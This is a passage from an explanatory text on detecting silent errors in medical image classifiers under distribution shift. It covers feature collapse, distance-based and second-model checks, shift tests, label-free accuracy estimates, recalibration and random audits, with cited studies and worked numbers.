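Some methods don't require choosing a distance. Postels and colleagues describe one that trains the network to reconstruct its input from the representation, which forces it to keep more information than the diagnosis requires. Another uses invertible networks, which lose no information before the last step. Even invertible networks can rate unfamiliar images as familiar, so keeping the information is not enough for a good uncertainty score.

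Developers can't add any of these protections to a frozen pretrained encoder, so what its representation contains depends on the pretraining. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that contrastive pretraining on very large datasets, in which a network learns to tell individual images apart, might also produce suitable representations. These could contain more than those of an encoder trained only to separate two diagnoses. However, contrastive training often treats recoloured copies of a picture as the same image, so the encoder may discard the colour difference between two cameras. If developers later fine-tune the encoder on diagnoses, training again rewards only the separation of classes, and collapse can return.

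### Cancers missing from the training data

MacDonald, Foley and colleagues (2023), in *Generalising uncertainty improves accuracy and safety of deep learning analytics*, tested spectral normalization in networks trained to identify 32 types of cancer from gene-expression data, which measure how active each gene is in a tissue sample. The test data came partly from other sources and included many metastatic tumours and some cancer types absent from training.

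One study compared four models with the same residual design: a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, Monte Carlo dropout with spectral normalization, and an ensemble of eight spectrally normalized networks. For types in the training data, all four were about 97% accurate on familiar samples and 80% to 82% on the test data. The expected calibration error on the test data was 16% for the plain network and about 5% for the two models with spectral normalization.

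The models scored almost the same on a measure that combines accuracy with the ranking of errors, but fixed thresholds transferred better with spectral normalization. MacDonald and colleagues chose uncertainty thresholds that gave an accuracy of 97.5% to 99% on accepted familiar samples, then applied them to the test data. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.2% for the plain network and 4.3% for dropout with spectral normalization. Part of this difference may come from dropout, which the plain network did not use at test time.

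Uncertainty was higher on average for cancer types absent from training, for which every prediction was wrong, but there were clear exceptions. All four models classified all 40 acral melanomas, which grow on the palms, soles and nail beds, as cutaneous melanoma, with the lowest median entropy of any unseen type. The models also classified all three fibrolamellar carcinomas, a rare liver cancer, as hepatocellular carcinoma, a more common one. Median entropy for the fibrolamellar cases was 0.1 for the plain network and 0.29 for dropout, but 1.8 for dropout with spectral normalization and 1.5 for the ensemble.

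MacDonald and colleagues considered whether such errors were *silent catastrophic failures*, meaning extremely confident errors on data far from the training data. They found no strong evidence for this, because most of the confident errors had a plausible biological explanation. The predicted cancer usually came from a similar tissue or cell type. Among pancreatic neuroendocrine tumours, for example, only those classified as another pancreatic cancer had low uncertainty in every model.

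The fibrolamellar result is consistent with feature collapse, though three samples are too few to establish it. The plain network gave confident predictions, but the gene data must have differed from the training samples in some way, because the spectrally normalized network responded to the difference. For acral melanoma, spectral normalization had no such effect, which is consistent with the two melanomas being biologically similar. That explanation does not rule out collapse, because training an encoder to separate 32 cancers does not require it to preserve differences between kinds of melanoma, even if the gene data contain them.

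### Telling collapse from resemblance

With labelled examples of the unfamiliar disease, developers can test the two explanations directly. They train two new classifiers to separate that disease from the class it is mistaken for, one on the original inputs and the other on only the old encoder's representations. Both need testing on held-out cases.

| Result with original inputs | Result with representations | Likely explanation | Possible remedy |
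|---|---|---|---|
| Separates them | Fails | Collapse: the encoder lost the difference | Retrain the encoder or use an earlier layer |
| Separates them | Separates them | The difference survived, but the uncertainty score misses it | Change the score |
| Fails | Fails | Resemblance: the input does not show the difference | Use another type of scan or test |

The result in the last row is the hardest to interpret, because a classifier can also fail for lack of examples. Forty acral melanomas might be enough for a rough answer, but three fibrolamellar carcinomas are not. Success can also be misleading if the two groups come from different hospitals, because the new classifier may separate them by hospital, as Zech and colleagues' network did with almost every X-ray. Both groups should therefore come from the same source.

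Collapse can also be partial. An encoder that outputs $x_1$ and $0.001x_2$ keeps the second input, and a new classifier can recover it by multiplying by 1,000, but a distance-based score would still miss most changes in $x_2$. Developers should therefore also check whether the distance between the two groups' representations is large compared with the spread within the familiar group.

Either cause could explain the malignant lesions that Bungert and colleagues found deep inside the benign cluster, since a map of representations does not show what the original images contained. In Mardhani's failed transfer, the features probably kept at least some of the relevant information, because new heads could detect disease on the second dataset from the same frozen features.

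## Checks that do not rely on the model's own uncertainty

Silent errors escape referral because the classifier's outputs for them look like its outputs for correct predictions. To catch them, a hospital needs other information, which it can get by comparing new images with the training images, using a second model, examining many incoming cases together or collecting new labels. The table shows which of the three causes each check can detect.

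| Check | What it needs | Changed meaning of images | Shortcut feature | Feature collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in feature space | Features of the training images | No | If the features contain both cues | No, if computed after the collapse |
| Comparison with another model | A separately trained model | No | If the other model ignores the shortcut | If the other model keeps the lost difference |
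| Test on a window of cases | Unlabelled cases from both sites | Only a change in prevalence | Sometimes | Depends on the features tested |
| Accuracy estimate without labels | Confidence scores from both sites | No | Partly | No |
| Random audit | Labels from the new site | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An audit reveals errors from any cause but does not identify the cause, which takes further tests.

### Distance from the training data

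González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, measured how unusual a scan's internal features are compared with those of the training scans. Their network outlines COVID-19 lesions on chest CT and learned from 160 scans. They took the features from the middle of the network, averaged neighbouring values to leave fewer than 10,000 numbers, and computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ over the training data. For new features $z$, the score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*:

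$$D(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. The software computes the distance for overlapping blocks of the scan and averages the results. It flags a scan if its average is higher than those of 95% of the training scans.

In the reversed-shortcut example, this score detects the reversed case if the features include both inputs, but not if they include only the shortcut. Suppose the features are the two inputs, with 0.01 added to each variance so that $\Sigma$ has an inverse. A training case then has a distance of 1, and the reversed case (1, −10) has a distance of about 397. If the encoder outputs only the shortcut, the reversed case also has a distance of 1, because a shortcut value of −10 was common in training.

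González and colleagues tested the score on 39 held-back scans from the training source and 70 scans from two other datasets. The AUROC in the table measures how well each score separated the two groups.

| Score | AUROC | Scans from new datasets accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSR | 0.61 | 84% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.75 | 79% |
| Feature distance | 0.96 | 4% |

The distance score flagged the badly outlined scans from the new datasets (Dice score below 0.6). It also flagged many well-outlined scans from these datasets and, judging from the reported detection error, about 14% of the held-out scans from the familiar source. It missed some badly outlined scans from the familiar source because their lesions were too small or differed from those in the training data.

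The score was weaker when the images changed less. On familiar scans with added noise, blur and similar artefacts, it accepted 45%, and many of the failures it missed had only slight artefacts. Another test used scans from 50 hospital patients with COVID-19 and 50 without it, most of whom had other lung diseases. The outlines were much worse for patients without COVID-19, but the distances were similar for both groups. The score showed that the scans came from an unfamiliar source, but not which outlines were wrong.

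Zenk and colleagues confirmed this difference on several datasets. The same distance method ranked first on most of them for detecting scans from a shifted source, but it was not among the best for detecting failed segmentations.

### Comparison with a separately trained model

A second model may have kept a difference that the classifier's encoder discarded, or may not rely on the same shortcut. Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *Great Models Think Alike*, compared a classifier with large general-purpose models such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs. The two models' features have different meanings and can't be compared directly, so Deng and colleagues ranked the classifier's training images by similarity to a new image, once with each model's features, and checked whether the same images came first.

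Suppose the comparison uses the three images that the classifier places nearest to the test image. Each adds $1/\ln(i+1)$ to the score, where $i$ is its position in the second model's ranking. Dividing the total by its highest possible value gives an agreement between 0 and 1. The agreement is 0.95 if the second model ranks the three images 1st, 2nd and 5th, and 0.22 if it ranks them 50th, 80th and 120th. The method then uses the agreement to adjust the classifier's confidence for the test image without changing the predicted class.

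On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, two such general-purpose models together raised a convolutional network's failure AUROC from 0.778 to 0.928. For a vision transformer the gain was much smaller, from 0.924 to 0.935. On sketches of ImageNet objects, the convolutional network's failure AUROC did not improve (0.794 before and 0.792 after). The study used no medical images.

Deng and colleagues also found that models pretrained on the same data gave similar agreement scores even when their designs differed. A hospital should therefore choose a second model with different training data. Even then, a general-purpose model could group skin images by whether they contain a ruler, and both models would then agree for the wrong reason.

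In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) use a second model to check medical segmentations. Their method needs only the image and the finished outline, so it also works on commercial software that hides its internal features. They draw the outlined organ onto the image in orange and pass the result through DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. They keep only the features from the outlined region and compute the Mahalanobis distance from these to the features of correctly outlined training images. A second score, which uses no neural network, compares the outline's shape, such as how close it is to a sphere, with the shapes of correct outlines.

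Joham and colleagues tested both scores on 86 prostate MRI scans from five new sites. The table gives each score's excess AURC (its AURC minus that of a perfect ranking), multiplied by 100. Lower is better. "Within sites" means they ranked each site's scans separately and averaged the results, and "pooled" means they ranked all scans together.

| Information used | Within sites | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
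| DINOv3, whole image | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| DINOv3, whole image with outline drawn in | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| DINOv3, outlined region only | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| DINOv3, outlined region with outline drawn in | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Shape of the outline | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The whole-image features mostly captured what a site's images look like, which does not show whether an outline is correct. Restricting the features to the outlined region and drawing in the outline together more than halved the excess error within sites. The best DINOv3 score and the shape score performed about as well as the pairwise Dice score of an ensemble (3.7), although the confidence intervals are wide.

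The pooled column can be misleading because some sites were much harder than others, with average Dice scores ranging from 0.18 to 0.89. A score that only separates the hardest site from the others ranks many failures correctly in a pooled test, but it doesn't help a radiologist at that site choose which scans to check. Joham and colleagues recommend reporting both results. Neither of their scores transfers directly to a classifier that outputs only a label, because a label has no shape or location to check.

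### Tests on a window of incoming cases

A hospital that only needs to know whether its data have changed can test many cases together. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes tests that compare a window of the most recent cases with a sample from the original source. These tests don't require labels.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard choice. For each output of the network, it compares the share of original cases below any given value with the share in a window of new cases, and finds the largest difference. With 1,000 original cases, a difference of about 14 percentage points is significant at the 5% level for a window of 100 cases, and about 6 points for a window of 1,000. If the network has several outputs, the software divides the significance level by the number of outputs to limit false alarms.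 Another test, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares averages of all features together.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues propose monitoring coverage, the share of inputs whose confidence meets a given threshold. Their method uses the original data to calculate confidence thresholds and the limits that coverage at each threshold should almost never violate. It raises an alarm when a window of new inputs violates those limits. In experiments on everyday photographs, the method was more powerful overall at detecting shift than the other tests and needed far less computation.

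A coverage test would have worked well in the thyroid study. The stricter mutual-information threshold was meant to pass half of the images, but only 20.5% of the new ones passed. Among 50 familiar images, the share that pass would usually fall between 36% and 64% by chance, so a hospital could have stopped the system after about 50 new images.

The alarm does not show which predictions are wrong, or whether any are. A harmless change in brightness can trigger it, while a rare new disease may affect too few cases in the window to be detected.

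Tests on the network's outputs can also miss a complete failure. In the reversed-shortcut example, a model with weights (0, 0.1) predicts +1 for half of the cases and −1 for the other half at both sites, so the distribution of its outputs doesn't change, although every prediction at the new site is wrong. A test on the inputs would detect the shift, because the combination (1, −10) never occurred in training. But if a new guideline redefines the disease and the images stay the same, no test on unlabelled images can detect the change.

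### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate how much performance has dropped. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues tested several of them on chest X-rays in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (2025).

The simplest estimate of accuracy on the new images is the average confidence, which equals the accuracy if the classifier is calibrated. *Difference of confidences* starts from the accuracy on labelled validation images and subtracts the drop in average confidence between the validation images and the new ones. If validation accuracy is 90% and average confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.88, the estimate is 85%. *Average threshold confidence* uses the confidence threshold that a share of validation images equal to the validation accuracy exceeds, here 90%. If 82% of the new images exceed it, the estimate is 82%.

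Flühmann and colleagues extended the last two methods by treating positive and negative predictions separately to estimate the numbers of missed cases and false alarms, which can be used to calculate other measures. They trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three public X-ray collections and tested every classifier on the other two. On new images from the training collection, the estimated accuracy was off by only 0.7 percentage points on average.

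The table shows the average errors on the other collections, in percentage points. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier detects, and positive predictive value is the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 47.6 |
| Average threshold confidence | 6.4 | 16.0 | 23.6 |
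| Average threshold confidence, separate for positive and negative predictions | 2.8 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

The best method was therefore useful for accuracy, but an error of 10 points in sensitivity could hide many missed patients.

Two simulations revealed larger problems. In one, Flühmann and colleagues added white bars to the sides of X-rays so that the bars predicted fluid around the lungs in 80% of the training images. They then varied how often the bars predicted the fluid correctly in the test images. When the bars misled the classifier more often, its performance and the estimates of it both fell, but the estimates were too optimistic. In the other, they changed the share of patients with the condition from its original 38% to values between 5% and 95%. Every method then gave poor estimates for at least some measures.

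These methods share the weakness of confidence-based referral because they calculate their estimates from the same confidence scores. In the earlier calibration example, among lesions given a malignancy probability of 0.03, 3% are malignant at one hospital and 30% at another. The classifier's accuracy on these lesions therefore falls from 97% to 70%, but all of the methods return the same estimate for both hospitals because the scores are identical.

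The classifier was less confident when the white bars indicated the wrong class, probably because the bars were also misleading in 20% of the training images. A shortcut that always held in training might not lower confidence at all when it fails. A falling estimate is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a stable one is weak evidence that the classifier still works.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a classifier's probabilities after training to match observed frequencies. The most common method, *temperature scaling*, divides the raw class scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. Developers choose $T$ on labelled validation images, and a value above 1 makes the classifier less confident.

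With two classes, this cannot change which cases are more confident than others. If $a$ is the logit, the confidence in the predicted class after scaling is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|a|/T}}$$

which increases with $|a|$ for any positive $T$. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75, so a threshold of 0.75 after scaling refers the same cases as a threshold of 0.9 before it. If the hospital keeps the threshold at 0.9, the system accepts only cases with an original confidence of at least 0.988. It refers more cases, but it could have done so without recalibration by raising the threshold.

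With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has class probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and almost 0, and another has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both start with a confidence of 0.6, but a temperature of $T = 2$ lowers the first to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.46.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical, and compared recalibration methods under realistic shifts such as new scanners and staining protocols. For single models, the most effective addition was to mix photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, into the images used for recalibration. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images worked well, and temperature scaling then performed at least as well as a more complex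 method designed for shift.

The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar data. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, $T$, so the textures must have worked by changing it, presumably to a higher value. A higher $T$ lowers confidence on all inputs, which is appropriate at a new site where accuracy is lower but makes the classifier underconfident at the original site.

Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles were better calibrated than single models. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend recalibrating each member before averaging and leaving out the textures, because they often made ensemble calibration worse. These results concern calibration error and the Brier score, so they do not show that any of the methods catches more silent errors at the same referral rate.

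### Auditing a random sample of accepted cases

The most direct check is to label a random sample of the cases that the system accepted. If a share $r$ of accepted predictions is wrong, the probability that $n$ audited cases contain at least one error is

$$1 - (1-r)^n$$

At an error rate of 2%, the probability of finding at least one error in 150 cases is 95%. The table gives the number of cases needed to reach this probability.

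| Error rate among accepted cases | Cases to audit |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

Audits reveal severe failures much sooner. In Mardhani's retinal study, about 35% of the accepted images from the new dataset were missed cases of disease, so a random audit of ten accepted images would have had a more than 98% chance of including at least one missed case.

If an audit of 150 cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 2%. If it finds three errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. The sample must come from the accepted cases, because errors among referred cases can't be used to estimate the rate of silent errors. When missed disease is the main concern, the hospital should sample the accepted negative predictions separately, because if 3% of patients have the disease, a random sample of 150 includes only four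 or five of them.

The work required depends on what counts as a reliable label. If a specialist needs two minutes per image, labeling 150 images takes five hours. But a second look at the image may not be enough. González and colleagues note that even trained radiologists may not immediately recognize a wrong outline of COVID-19 lesions. A specialist can also miss a cancer that the image does not show clearly. Only a biopsy or later follow-up then reveals the error. Patients with a negative prediction may never have a biopsy, so relying on existing biopsy results would leave out many of the cases that matter most.

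Waiting for a diagnosis also delays the warning. If the system accepts 50 cases a day and the diagnoses take 60 days, it will have accepted 3,000 cases before the first results arrive. At an error rate of 2%, about 60 of them would be silent errors. A hospital can reduce this risk by having specialists read every image during an initial period while the classifier runs without affecting decisions.

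Setting a new threshold takes more labels than detecting a problem. Suppose the hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted predictions are wrong. Auditing 59 cases and finding no errors is enough, but a system with a true error rate of 2% would pass this test only about 30% of the time. With 234 cases and up to six errors allowed, it would pass about 80% of the time. These numbers apply to one threshold chosen in advance. Testing several thresholds on the same cases increases the chance that one passes by luck, so each needs a stricter test.

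A new threshold helps only if the model still tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Mardhani's entropy score barely separated errors from correct predictions on the new dataset, so the labels would have been more useful for training a new head.

### Tests that identify the cause

The right remedy for silent errors found in an audit depends on their cause. To test whether the cause is a shortcut, developers can alter the suspected cue and leave the rest of the image unchanged. For example, they might remove the ruler from photographs of malignant lesions, add a ruler to photographs that lack one, and measure how much the predicted probability changes. Editing a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image shows how much of the change comes from the editing itself, as in the X-ray study by DeGrave and colleagues.

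Developers who have enough labelled images may not need to edit them. They can instead build test sets in which the cue predicts the correct label for anywhere from none to all of the images, as Flühmann and colleagues did with the white bars. Every set needs the same share of diseased patients, because otherwise a change in prevalence could explain the results. A large drop in accuracy when the cue predicts the wrong label shows that the classifier relies on it. Both tests require someone to suspect the cue first.

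To test for feature collapse, developers can compare the information in the features with the information in the inputs, using the two new classifiers described in the previous section. A quicker test is to compute the distance score at several layers. In the study by González and colleagues, features from the middle of the network separated the new datasets from the familiar one with an AUROC of 0.96, but features from its last block gave 0.50, no better than chance. Such a drop suggests that the later layers lost the difference between the datasets, although it could also occur because a Gaussian distribution fits their features poorly. The test needs no diagnoses, but it shows only whether the features distinguish the sites, and features that do so may still fail to distinguish two diseases.

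To detect a change in what the labels mean, the hospital has to compare labels. Readers from both sites can label the same mixed set of images without knowing where each came from. If the two groups disagree systematically, some of the model's apparent errors come from different labelling rules. Zenk and colleagues suspected this in one of the COVID-19 datasets, where the segmentations scored poorly although the network had found most of the lesions.

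If the readers agree, the hospital can check whether a change in prevalence explains the errors. When only prevalence has changed, the odds of disease are multiplied by the same factor at every predicted probability. Suppose the classifier was calibrated at the original site, and 30% of the lesions with a predicted probability of 0.03 are malignant at the new one. The odds have risen about 14-fold, so about 93% of lesions with a predicted probability of 0.5 should be malignant. If the audit finds 93%, correcting for prevalence should solve the problem, but if it finds 50%, prevalence alone cannot explain the errors, and the hospital should look for a difference in the patients, the equipment or the appearance of the disease.
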